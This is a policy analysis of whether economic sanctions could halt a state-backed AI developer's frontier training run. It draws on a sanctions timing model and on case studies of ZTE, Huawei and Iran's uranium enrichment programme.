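The model in van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's article tries to explain why some sanctions work at once, some after a delay and some never. It has two processes that pull in opposite directions. Through adjustment, the target moves workers and capital into other industries and the damage shrinks. Through learning, the target sees the sender carry out its threat again and again, and becomes more convinced that the sanctions will last. After t periods of sanctions, the target gives in if

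p × (q × δ^t × D + E) ≥ G + (1 − p) × q × δ^t × S

The left-hand side is the loss the target expects from holding out, and the right-hand side is what it expects to gain. The symbols mean:

- p: the target's current estimate of the probability that the sender will impose the sanctions in the next period
- D: the damage per period that the target can eventually escape by reorganising its economy
- E: the damage per period that it can never escape
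- G: what it gains per period from the forbidden activity
- S: the income from specialising in exports, which it gives up by reorganising and will miss if the sanctions don't come
- δ^t: the share of D and S that is left after t periods of adjustment
- q: a factor that converts these shrinking amounts into an equivalent steady amount, given how much the target discounts the future

In their main example, D and E are both 1.5, G and S are both 1, and a fifth of what remains of D and S disappears each period. The target starts out thinking that sanctions are as likely as not, as if it had seen the sender carry out 7 of 14 earlier threats. Each further period of sanctions adds one to both numbers. With their discount rate, q is about 0.36, and the formula gives these results:

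| Periods of sanctions | Target's estimate p | Avoidable damage left | Expected loss from holding out | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 61% | 41% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 63% | 33% | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The target gives in after five periods, although by then it has escaped two thirds of the avoidable damage. Small changes to the example greatly alter the delay. If the unavoidable damage E is 1.3 instead of 1.5, the target holds out for 16 periods, and if E is 1.1, it holds out for 63. If E is 0.9, which is less than G, the target never gives in. But if the target initially thinks that sanctions have a 59% chance instead of 50%, it complies before they begin. A coalition that needs quick results would therefore gain a lot from being believed at the outset.

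A period in the model can be any length from a day to a year. If each period is a month, the target in the main example gives in after five months, a few weeks after a 133-day training run has ended. A coalition that added a new measure every week might convince a developer sooner than one that imposed a single package and reviewed it twice a year.

The model probably overstates how well sanctions would work against AI training, because it assumes that the forbidden activity yields the same benefit in every period. A training run yields almost nothing until it is finished. Each week, the developer has less time left to endure sanctions for the same benefit, so its reasons for holding out grow stronger even as it learns that the coalition is serious. For a government that sees superintelligence as decisive, G may also be larger than E, in which case waiting achieves nothing.

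Adjustment also weakens the political pressure. In van Bergeijk and Sajjad Dizaji's statistical model of Iran, sanctions had a significant political effect only in the first two years.

### A target that prepares

A target that prepares for sanctions gets some of the benefits of adjustment before they begin. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk calculate when a target that knows the starting date should begin to reorganise. In their example, a target that puts the chance of sanctions at 70% does best to start two periods ahead, or four if adjustment is slower and removes only 5% of the avoidable damage each period instead of 20%. Any earlier warning makes no difference. The target's estimate of the sender's resolve doesn't change while it prepares, because the sender hasn't yet done anything. Announcing sanctions in advance therefore makes compliance less likely and doesn't bring it forward.

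Even a target that has decided to comply will continue the forbidden activity until the sanctions start, as long as the activity is profitable. This could be decisive for a developer, because two months' notice would let it complete nearly half of a 133-day run without defying the coalition.

International bodies often give such notice without meaning to. Before the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, it must determine that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and its earlier resolutions tend to use similar language. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk read this as a diplomatic hint that offers the target a dignified way out but also alerts it to the need to stockpile. Van Bergeijk's column cites the European sanctions on the former Yugoslavia as an example of lengthy negotiations.

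### How soon the costs arrive

Governments can impose sanctions within days when they agree, but the target may not change course even if the economic damage is severe. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, governments decided on and implemented near-global sanctions within four days. By one estimate in the CEPR column, the sanctions cost Iraq half its GDP in 1991. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, economists tended to think the sanctions would make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year. He didn't, and the United States and its allies went to war.

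Most sanctions do much less damage. Sanctioned countries often have other troubles, so Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2020), in *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, compared them with countries that had only been threatened with sanctions. They also checked that the sanctioned economies weren't already declining. GDP per head fell by 2.8% over the first two years of sanctions. Most of the harm came in the early years, but the economies still hadn't recovered three years after the sanctions ended. Financial sanctions and sanctions imposed by the United States alone accounted for most of the effect. A loss of 2.8% is far too small to stop a government from paying for a training run that costs $28 million a month.

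Annual figures can't show what happens in the first few months of sanctions. Monthly records of cross-border payments are better for this. *Cheap Talk?* (Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) used Germany's monthly records to study sanctions on 23 countries between 1999 and 2014. German financial dealings with those countries fell substantially after the sanctions began. This fits with banks' habit of dropping risky customers quickly, but the records cover only the German side and don't show whether the targets found banks elsewhere.

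### Companies that governments protect

The average effect of sanctions on a national economy may be a poor guide to their effect on one company. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) studied nearly 600 firms linked to the people and companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned over Ukraine from 2014. It compared each firm with others in the same country and industry to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the simultaneous fall in oil prices. On average, a targeted company lost about a quarter of its revenue, over half the value of its assets and a third of its staff relative to its peers. The sanctions didn't legally apply to subsidiaries in which sanctioned companies held only a minority stake, but these suffered about as much as the subsidiaries that sanctioned companies controlled. A developer that put its data centre into a company it owned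 49% of might therefore gain less protection than the law suggests.

Firms that the Russian government had classed as strategic before the sanctions were largely spared these losses. A listing would be a serious threat to an AI company if it suffered as much as the other targets did, because losing a third of its staff in the middle of a training run could delay the model by months.

Ahn and Ludema explain this with a model in which sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from foreign supplies. The government then offers to buy some of the firm's output. If the government values that output enough, it can dictate the terms by credibly threatening to nationalise a firm that refuses. Under those terms, the government takes the firm's profits in good times and covers its losses in bad ones, so it pays more when sanctions raise costs, and the firm keeps operating. A less valuable firm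 has to absorb the loss itself and may close.

A frontier AI developer would be an obvious candidate for such protection. The later version of *The sword and the shield* (2019) finds that protecting strategic firms adds substantially to what sanctions cost the regime. Sanctions on the developer would therefore still cost the state money, but they would affect the training only if the government decided that protection was too expensive. The sanctioned firms also lost more in industries that depended on Western services, which a government may find harder to replace than money.

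### Threats that never became sanctions

All of these figures leave out the cases in which a threat was enough. A target that expects to give in once sanctions start has good reason to give in earlier and avoid the damage. The targets that do face sanctions are mostly those that doubted the threat or had already decided to accept the damage, so a database of imposed sanctions contains a disproportionate number of the hardest cases. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets change their policies in over half of the cases in TIES when threats are included. TIES still leaves out governments that hold back before anyone threatens them, such as those that Miller thinks sanctions deterred from starting nuclear programmes.

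The threat of sanctions can sway leaders even when the stakes are high. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, the prospect of sanctions was reportedly important in President Saleh's decision to give up power in Yemen in 2012, and influenced President Kiir's decision to sign South Sudan's peace agreement in 2015. Threats work better when the demand is precise and the expected cost is high. A halt agreement could meet both conditions by limiting the size of training runs and naming the banks that would cut off anyone who exceeded the limit. But sanctions generally succeed more often over less important issues, so the success rate in TIES may overstate how often they would work in a dispute about superintelligence.

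A developer that starts a forbidden run has already ignored the agreement's threat of sanctions. If it did so because it doubted the coalition would act, a quick and severe freeze might change its mind within weeks. If it expected sanctions and went ahead anyway, the record of imposed sanctions is the better guide, and only about 13% of those succeeded in their first year. If these successes were spread evenly over the year, about 5% of sanctions would have worked within 133 days of taking effect. Detection and negotiation would use up part of that time. The coalition can expect to impose costs during training, but any concession will usually come after the run has ended.

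## ZTE and Huawei: one company halted in weeks, one that adapted over years

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the strongest evidence that outside pressure can stop a technology company within the time a training run takes. On 15 April 2018 the United States banned sales of American parts, software and technology to ZTE. By 9 May its main operations had stopped, and by 8 June it had agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. Huawei, a larger rival, came under a similar ban a year later, but its sales kept growing for more than a year before falling, and by 2025 they had nearly returned to their peak.

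Both bans were export controls, so neither case directly shows what frozen bank accounts would do. The two companies differed mainly in how long they could keep working with the supplies they already had. A developer with a finished data centre could probably keep working longer than either.

### How the ban stopped ZTE

The ban punished ZTE for an earlier offence. The company had spent years building telecoms networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and had also shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it accepted a combined civil and criminal penalty of $1.19 billion, according to the *Order Activating Denial Order* (2018) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The settlement included a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American exports, but the bureau suspended it.

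A year later ZTE admitted making false statements to the bureau about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. The bureau then activated the order, which took effect immediately and was due to last almost seven years (Covington, *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE*, 2018).

ZTE needed a steady supply of chips to build phones and base stations, and it kept few in reserve. Asia Times (2018) estimated that ZTE had enough parts for about a month's production, or two months including those its agents held. Analysts in Bloomberg's *U.S. Ban Risks Leaving China's Rising Tech Star 'Half Dead'* (2018) also estimated one to two months. An analyst at the bank Nomura thought that American parts made up only 10–15% of ZTE's production costs, but that the company couldn't easily replace them. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's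 magazine, reported that ZTE bought 70% of its smartphone chips from Qualcomm, an American company.

ZTE's revenue fell 57%, from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2018 to 11.9 billion in the second. It recovered to 19.3 billion yuan in the third quarter and 26.7 billion in the fourth, according to ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement*, although Meyer (2018), in *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, had thought the ban might have finished the company off. Even the shutdown of ZTE's main business only moderately reduced its spending on research and development, which was 16% lower in 2018 than in 2017.

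The settlement of 8 June required ZTE to pay $1 billion and deposit another $400 million in an American bank. ZTE would lose the deposit if it broke the terms again. Its whole board resigned on 29 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the ban on 13 July in its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The ban had lasted 89 days, as long as Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

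ZTE had good reason to settle quickly. The $1 billion fine was less than a tenth of its revenue for the year, and paying it let the company resume nearly everything it had been doing. A halt coalition would be asking a developer to give up its main product, the model itself, perhaps permanently. The developer would probably hold out longer than ZTE did.

The speed of the case also depends on the date from which it is measured. ZTE sent the first of its false letters on 30 November 2016 and didn't admit the deception until 6 March 2018. The bureau acted 40 days later, and ZTE's operations ceased within another 24 days. The shutdown therefore came about 17 months after the first false letter, and for about 15 of those months the American government didn't know about the deception. A developer that kept its training secret for as long, and was then shut down as quickly, could complete three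 133-day runs and most of a fourth.

### Whether frozen accounts would have worked as fast

ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) told investors that the company had ceased its main operations but still had sufficient cash. It had stopped because it couldn't buy parts.

If the United States had instead frozen ZTE's dollars but left American companies free to sell to it, ZTE could still have collected yuan through local banks in China, where it earned 64% of its 2018 revenue. It would have had trouble paying Qualcomm, but a Chinese distributor might have bought the chips and resold them to ZTE for yuan. The distributor would have charged for the risk, and some deliveries would have arrived late. These problems probably would not have shut down the company's main business in 24 days.

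A full freeze by the US Treasury would have been much more severe, because it would have barred Qualcomm from selling to ZTE, whoever was paying. ZTE would probably have run out of parts about as quickly as it did, but the loss of supplies would still have been what stopped it. A freeze can therefore work as fast as an export ban if the target constantly needs to buy from sellers who obey it. An AI developer in the middle of a training run buys very little apart from electricity and labour, and it can usually get both at home.

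ZTE might have run out of money later. Its operations used 10 billion yuan more than they brought in over the second and third quarters, because it still had bills to pay while it couldn't make its products. A freeze on top of the export ban would have made that period harder to survive. Losing sales matters less to a developer that has set aside enough money for the training run, because it doesn't need to sell anything until the model is finished.

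### Huawei had time to prepare

Huawei began stockpiling American chips at the end of 2018, soon after its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, was arrested in Canada, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). It may have started earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Huawei bought unusually many chips throughout the second half of 2018 and had stored enough to last between three months and a year. ZTE had shut down that spring, which almost certainly alerted Huawei to the risk of losing its American suppliers.

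The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. A temporary licence softened the effect for three months, and Huawei already had about a year's supply of certain components, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei built up a year's worth of chip inventory expecting a ban*. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2019) thought Huawei's parts would last two or three months. Both estimates could be right, because a company with a year's supply of processors but two months' supply of power chips can keep making phones for only two months.

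The listing also left a large gap, because foreign factories could still make the many chips that Huawei designed itself. Huawei spent the following year buying more of its other supplies. It spent 167.4 billion yuan ($23.45 billion) on chips, components and materials in 2019, which was 73% more than the year before and about a fifth of its revenue. By May 2020 it had enough of the most essential chips, mostly for servers, to last one and a half to two years, according to Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting*.

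That month the United States closed the gap by blocking Huawei from getting advanced chips made anywhere with American technology or software. Huawei's phones depended on these chips, and the company had no long-term alternative.

The revenue and cash figures below come from Huawei's annual reports, including the *2024 Annual Report*, and from the 2025 results that Huawei (2026) announced in March. Cash includes short-term investments.

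| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Cash at year end (billion yuan) | Phones shipped (million) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 265.9 | 206 | Stockpiling begins |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 371.0 | 240 | Entity List, May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 357.4 | 188.5 | Block on foreign-made chips, May |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 416.3 | under 36 | First full year without Honor, its budget phone brand |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 373.5 | — | |
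| 2023 | 704.2 | 475.3 | — | Phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 372.2 | 48.9 | |
| 2025 | 880.9 | — | 46.7 (China only) | |

Huawei sold more in 2019, the year of its listing, than ever before. Its revenue rose by 19%, and it shipped 16.5% more phones despite weaker sales abroad, according to Song's *Huawei ships 240 million smartphones in 2019, up 16.5% year-on-year*. Revenue first fell in the last quarter of 2020, by 11%, according to Fortune (2021). That quarter began more than 16 months after the listing.

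The 2020 rule worked much faster, and it is the fairer comparison with the ban on ZTE. Huawei's revenue was falling within about seven months, and it fell 29% in 2021, the worst year. Even so, a developer that began a 133-day training run on the day of the rule, 15 May 2020, would have finished on 25 September, a few days before the start of the first quarter in which Huawei's revenue fell.

### What Huawei protected

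Huawei's phone business suffered most of the damage. Its phone shipments fell by more than 81% in 2021, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of the chip shortage, because the 2020 total included Honor, a phone brand Huawei sold late that year. The sale also helped Huawei's remaining chips last longer.

Huawei had more chips for its other businesses than for its phones. In March 2021 one analyst expected its chip stockpile to run out within months. The same day Ken Hu, one of its chairmen, said the company had spent a lot of cash on a two-year stockpile and had enough for its corporate customers (Cha, *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage*). They were probably talking about different chips. Huawei's phone sales collapsed in 2021, but the company reported stable sales to phone networks and growing sales to other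 companies.

Huawei also raised its research and development budget in 2021 to 142.7 billion yuan, or 22.4% of revenue, both the highest in ten years. By 2025 the budget had reached 192.3 billion. This illustrates the gap between economic effect and programme effect, because the sanctions cost Huawei more than a quarter of its revenue, but it increased spending on the technology it most wanted to keep. It could do this because it made a profit every year and had larger cash reserves at the end of 2021 than before the listing.

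A financial sanction might have hurt this part of the business more than the export controls did. Huawei's accounts don't show how much of its cash it held in banks that would have obeyed an American freeze. A freeze in 2019 could have forced Huawei to choose between research and stockpiling if a large share of that cash was abroad, but if most of it was in China, the company could have kept paying its engineers there for years.

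### The return, and the AI chips

In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by releasing the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made in China, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei had needed about three years after the 2020 rule to produce a substitute good enough for an expensive phone. Nobody could develop such a replacement during a training run, so a developer that needs new chips halfway through must already have another supplier.

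Huawei's recovery is still incomplete after more than six years. Its 2025 revenue was about 1% below its 2020 peak. It shipped 48.9 million phones in 2024, a fifth of the 2019 figure, and sold 95% of them in China, according to Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025). Peng reported in *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* that Huawei led the Chinese market in 2025 for the first time in five years. The sanctions partly succeeded, because they did lasting damage to Huawei's foreign phone business, but most of that damage came too late to matter for a training run of a few months.

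Huawei also makes AI chips, called Ascend, and sells computing built on them. It reported in 2021 that more than 20 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres. In 2024 its cloud business launched CloudMatrix, a system for supplying AI computing power. Chinese developers have since trained language models on Huawei chips.

It is much less clear how many AI chips Huawei was making by 2026. When Huawei announced its 2025 results, it said AI was helping its computing business but didn't say how many chips it had made. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reported that cloud computing revenue had fallen and that the company was still suffering from the 2020 block on advanced chips. Its output therefore probably remained well below what it could have sold. Without production figures, though, a coalition can't tell how quickly a developer supplied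 by Huawei could replace or enlarge its cluster.

How much Huawei's output matters depends on whether China joins the halt. If it did, the Chinese government could order Huawei to stop supplying AI chips to developers that broke the agreement. If it stayed out, a ban on American chips would limit how fast a Chinese developer could expand but would no longer cap its compute stockpile.

### Why the outcomes differed

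The size of each company's reserves explains most of the difference. ZTE had parts for a month or two, while Huawei had up to two years' worth of its most important server chips. Huawei's phone business, which lacked a long-term source of processors, suffered much more than its network business.

Huawei also had more time to prepare, though ZTE had a warning too. ZTE had been under a suspended denial order for more than a year, and it apparently did not build a large stock of parts. It may have expected its false statements to go undiscovered, or thought another fine was the worst it would face. Huawei had about five months between Meng's arrest and the listing, and another year before the United States closed the main gap. A coalition that starts with a weak measure and tightens it a year later would give a developer the same chance to prepare.

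State backing didn't keep ZTE running. Its largest shareholder, with 30%, was a state-owned company, but the Chinese government couldn't replace the missing American chips within a month. This is a limit on the protection that Ahn and Ludema found among Russia's strategic firms. A government can cover a company's losses indefinitely, but it needs years to build a domestic supplier. A developer whose chips are already installed doesn't need such a supplier during a training run.

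Substitutes came too late to help either company at first. In 2018 the Nomura analyst thought it would be another five to ten years before ZTE could survive without American suppliers. Huawei spent heavily on research and replaced its best phone processors in about three years, while its stockpile kept the rest of the business going.

### Which company a developer resembles

A company can work without new supplies for roughly its stock divided by the rate at which it uses that stock. ZTE's stock was one twelfth of a year's purchases, so it could last about a month. Unlike a phone maker, which uses up a processor with every phone it ships, a data centre can keep using the same chips.

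Even if a tenth of its chips failed each year, a developer could work for a year without replacements and still have 90% of its cluster. It would be in a similar position to Huawei's network business in 2021, but a stronger one, because Huawei used up parts with every product it sold.

Some developers are in a position much closer to ZTE's. A developer that rents its chips from a company inside the coalition has no stock of its own. One that still lacks network switches or cooling equipment is also vulnerable, since a cluster, like a phone, needs all its parts. The ban on ZTE also covered software. Software already installed on a cluster would usually keep working, but a developer could be disrupted if it relied on foreign engineers to fix faults or on a licence that a foreign supplier could disable.

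The coalition therefore has its best chance while the developer is still stockpiling. Huawei spent more than $23 billion on parts and materials in 2019, and it needed banks to send much of that money abroad. A freeze at the start of that year could have prevented many of the purchases. But to do the same to an AI developer, the coalition would have to freeze the developer's money while it was only buying chips, perhaps before it had broken any rule.

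## Iran: an economy hit within months and a nuclear programme that went on

Iran is the closest precedent for using sanctions against an AI training effort. Foreign governments used sanctions to put pressure on a whole economy in order to stop one technical programme, and for years inspectors counted that programme's machines and output every three months. The timing of the effects on the economy and on the programme is therefore fairly clear. North Korea also advanced its nuclear programme under sanctions, but inspectors were absent for most of that time.

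The disputed activity is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3–5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, recorded how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much gas it had enriched.

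### From the Swift ban to the 2015 agreement

In November 2011 an IAEA report led the United States and other countries to impose new sanctions, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA*. The following March the European Union had Iranian banks cut off from Swift, which van Bergeijk notes was the first use of that measure. The EU's embargo on Iranian oil took full effect in July 2012. Over the previous four years, the oil industry had accounted for 83% of Iran's exports, 34% of government revenue and 24% of GDP, according to Dizaji and van Bergeijk's *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (2012).

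The sanctions hurt Iran's economy within months. The rial lost more than half its open-market value in the year to October 2012, and oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. Van Bergeijk estimates that Iran's trade fell by 14–18% relative to the size of its economy over the same two years. The economist Mohammad Farzanegan, quoted in The National's *War pushes Iran's fragile economy closer to its limits* (2026), compares the fall in GDP per head after the 2012 sanctions with the fall forecast for 2026. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the economy to shrink by 6.1% that year.

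Enrichment sped up over the same period. The table shows the weight of uranium gas enriched to up to 5% and the number of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant.

| Date | Stage of the dispute | Produced since 2007 (kg) | Still held (kg) | Centrifuges installed at Natanz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | A month before the Swift ban | 5,451 | — | about 9,100 |
| November 2012 | Four months into the full oil embargo | 7,611 | — | about 10,400 |
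| November 2013 | Days before the interim deal | 10,357 | 7,154 | 16,428 |
| February 2014 | Interim deal in force | — | 7,609 | 16,428 |
| November 2014 | Talks on a final agreement | — | 8,290 | — |

In the 21 months from February 2012 to November 2013, under the toughest sanctions it had yet faced, Iran installed about 80% more centrifuges and nearly doubled the total amount of enriched gas it had produced. Production rose from 5.3 kg a day in the months before this period to an average of 7.7 kg a day during it. The November 2013 figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013). The new centrifuges included about 1,000 of a more advanced type, which Iran began installing in early 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013).

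Iran did hold back in some ways. About 8,800 centrifuges were running at Natanz in February 2012, according to Arms Control Association's *February 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012), and roughly the same number in November 2013, so thousands of newly installed machines stood idle. Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* reports that Iran also filled its underground plant at Fordow with 2,784 centrifuges but used only 696. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, Iran had made 277 kg of uranium enriched to 20% but stockpiled only 133 kg. The Center puts the minimum for one weapon at 155 kg and thinks that was also Israel's red line. Iran may therefore have held back more from fear of an air strike than because of sanctions. The idle centrifuges also gave it something to trade away in talks.

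Farzanegan (2023) concludes that the sanctions reduced Iran's military spending. Enrichment probably cost so much less than the armed forces that the government could keep funding it while cutting other spending.

Sanctions had their first clear effect on the nuclear programme in the autumn of 2013. Hassan Rouhani became president in August, and over the next three months Iran installed only four more of its older centrifuges at Natanz, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013). In the interim deal of 24 November, Iran agreed to stop expanding the programme and to stop enriching uranium to 20% in return for limited sanctions relief. The IAEA (2014) confirmed that by February 2014 Iran was diluting or converting its remaining uranium gas enriched to 20%. Its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing until the final agreement of July 2015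 required Iran to give up nearly all of it.

### The case that sanctions brought Iran to negotiate

Defenders of sanctions have a good case that the sanctions brought Iran to negotiate. Rouhani had campaigned on getting them lifted, and van Bergeijk thinks economic hardship may have been an important force behind his election. But the interim deal came 20 months after the Swift ban, and the final agreement came 40 months after the ban. The first UN sanctions dated from December 2006, almost seven years before the interim deal. Even 20 months is more than four times the length of a 133-day training run.

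The United States also compromised. American and Iranian officials held secret talks in Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election, and Washington eventually stopped insisting that Iran end all enrichment. The UN Security Council had demanded a full suspension since 2006, and Iran never agreed to one. A halt coalition would have less room to compromise if it wanted no frontier training at all, though it could offer to permit runs below a certain size.

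The agreement could also undo much of what Iran had gained while the sanctions were taking effect. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service, and inspectors could check both. So a sanction that took 20 months was still useful, but it probably wouldn't be against a developer that could keep hidden copies of a finished model.

### How long the political pressure lasts

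Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, used a statistical model of Iran to estimate how long sanctions keep up the pressure. The model predicts several quantities each year from their values in earlier years:

y(t) = A₁ y(t−1) + … + Aₚ y(t−p) + B x(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the list of quantities in year t, and the A terms measure how much each of the previous p years affects them. The x(t) term allows for the 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq, and ε(t) is whatever the past doesn't explain. The largest model in the 2012 working paper has six quantities: oil and gas income per head, government consumption, imports, investment, GDP per head, and a score for how democratic the political system is. To simulate an embargo, Dizaji and van Bergeijk lowered oil and gas income by one standard deviation and traced the effect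 on the other quantities over ten years.

In the 2013 version, sanctions moved the political score towards democracy, but the effect was significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six to seven years, as the economy adjusted. In the working paper, the effect was significant only in the first year, and the later reversal was never significant. The economic damage lasted longer, with GDP per head falling for five years. Someone judging the sanctions by the economy might therefore think they were still gaining force after their political effect had ended.

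The 20 months between the Swift ban and the interim deal fit the two-year window, but this is weak support for the model. The working paper uses fewer than 50 annual observations, which end by 2008, before the sanctions it was meant to assess. The model treats an embargo like any other fall in oil income, and shocks to that income explain less than a fifth of the variation in the political score. Van Bergeijk expected the political effect to reverse in 2017 or 2018, but this could not be tested because the 2015 agreement lifted most of the sanctions first.

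The model also measures only whether a country becomes more democratic, not its uranium enrichment. A more democratic government may be more willing to compromise, but Iran was adding centrifuges for most of the period when the model predicts the strongest political effect.

### Why the agreement aimed at a year

Breakout time is how long a state would need to go from its current position to the forbidden capability. The 2015 negotiators used a narrower version, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. The calculation is

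breakout time = enrichment work still needed / (centrifuges × work each does per day)

The next table applies it to the 5,060 centrifuges that the agreement let Iran run, assuming that each does 0.9 standard units of enrichment work a year and that a weapon needs 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Starting material | Work still needed (units) | Days with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 5,400 | 430 |
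| Enriched to 3.5% | about 1,300 | 105 |
| Enriched to 20% | about 260 | 21 |
| Enriched to 60% | about 60 | 5 |

These figures are rough because they depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste, and they omit the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. But about three quarters of the work goes into reaching 3.5% enrichment, and almost 99% is done by 60%, which is why the negotiators cared so much about the stockpile.

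In late 2013 Iran had several times as much low-enriched uranium gas as it needed for one weapon, and its 8,840 running centrifuges could have enriched enough of it to weapons grade in about two months. American officials estimated two to three months. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited the stock to 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Starting with those 300 kg saves less than a fifth of the enrichment work for one weapon, so producing enough weapons-grade uranium would take about a year.

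The Obama administration wanted Iran to need a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, so that inspectors would have time to detect a breach and governments to respond with sanctions or force. The response window in proposals for AI agreements is based on the same idea. But a training run's checkpoints are harder to limit than a uranium stockpile. By a late checkpoint, most of the work is done, as it is with uranium enriched to 60%, and the checkpoint is far easier to copy and hide.

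### Enrichment after the American withdrawal

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November. Before the withdrawal, a dollar cost almost 40,000 rials on the open market (李, 2026, *伊朗货币里亚尔汇率再创新低*). By late September 2018 it cost more than 150,000. Most of the rial's fall came before the main oil and banking sanctions legally took effect, because traders had been expecting them since May.

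Iran stayed within the agreement's enrichment limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps from July 2019. It resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the advance as a response to American sanctions. Other events contributed too. Iran's parliament ordered 20% enrichment after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and the government announced 60% two days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018.

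The renewed sanctions hurt the economy quickly, but the nuclear programme they were meant to restrain grew. Iran had accepted limits on the programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and once the United States withdrew that relief, Iran had much less reason to observe the limits. A halt coalition could have the same problem if it sanctioned a developer that was still partly complying with the agreement.

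Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was growing fastest shortly before the war of 2025. It rose from 274.8 kg to 408.6 kg between February and May of that year, while Iran and the United States were negotiating, as Fortune (2025) reported. The IAEA's director general said that 440.9 kg, the last estimate of the stock, could be enough for as many as ten weapons. By that measure, Iran had added enough for about three weapons in three months.

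### Telling sanctions from bombs and a blockade

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iranian officials have since said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If they are right, 12 days of war stopped an activity that more than 18 years of sanctions had not. But Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, which would leave the country with most of the material it would need for a weapon.

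The UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure called snapback. The 2015 agreement had suspended them, and any of the remaining parties could restore them by notifying the Security Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

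Britain, France and Germany used snapback because Iran had not opened direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for its near-weapons-grade uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Iran says it had stopped enriching uranium three months earlier, so the sanctions can't be credited with stopping it. Their clearest early effect on the nuclear dispute was to worsen it, since Iran responded by suspending a new deal on inspections.

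Snapback reduced the formal decision to 30 days, but the Europeans started the procedure more than six years after Iran's first breaches. They had hoped to revive the agreement, and the threat was useful to them only until they carried it out. Members of a coalition that writes automatic sanctions into a halt agreement may be just as reluctant to trigger them.

In 2026 the economic damage became much worse, but sanctions were only one cause. A dollar cost 1.15 million rials in late November 2025, two months after snapback. By late January it cost 1.5 million, according to Reuters' *Iran's rial hits new low after unrest sparked by economic crisis*, a rise of about 30%. The falling currency had set off protests in December, which the security forces crushed. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February, followed by an American naval blockade. By 29 November the dollar's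 price had doubled from its January level to more than 3 million rials, according to Xinhua's *Iran's currency hits record low* (2026).

The IMF's forecasts also suggest that the war did most of the damage. In January, with the UN sanctions already back in force, the IMF expected Iran's economy to grow by 1.1% in 2026. By April it expected a fall of 6.1%, which it linked to damaged infrastructure, lower production and exports, and disruption around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Iran International's *Araghchi, Omani counterpart discuss Hormuz in Muscat*. In October it forecast a fall of 7.6%, this time also citing tighter sanctions, along with renewed fighting and the return of the blockade, as Infobae's *El FMI prevé una contracción de la economía de Irán* (2026) reported. These estimates are uncertain because the IMF relies partly on figures from Iran's government.

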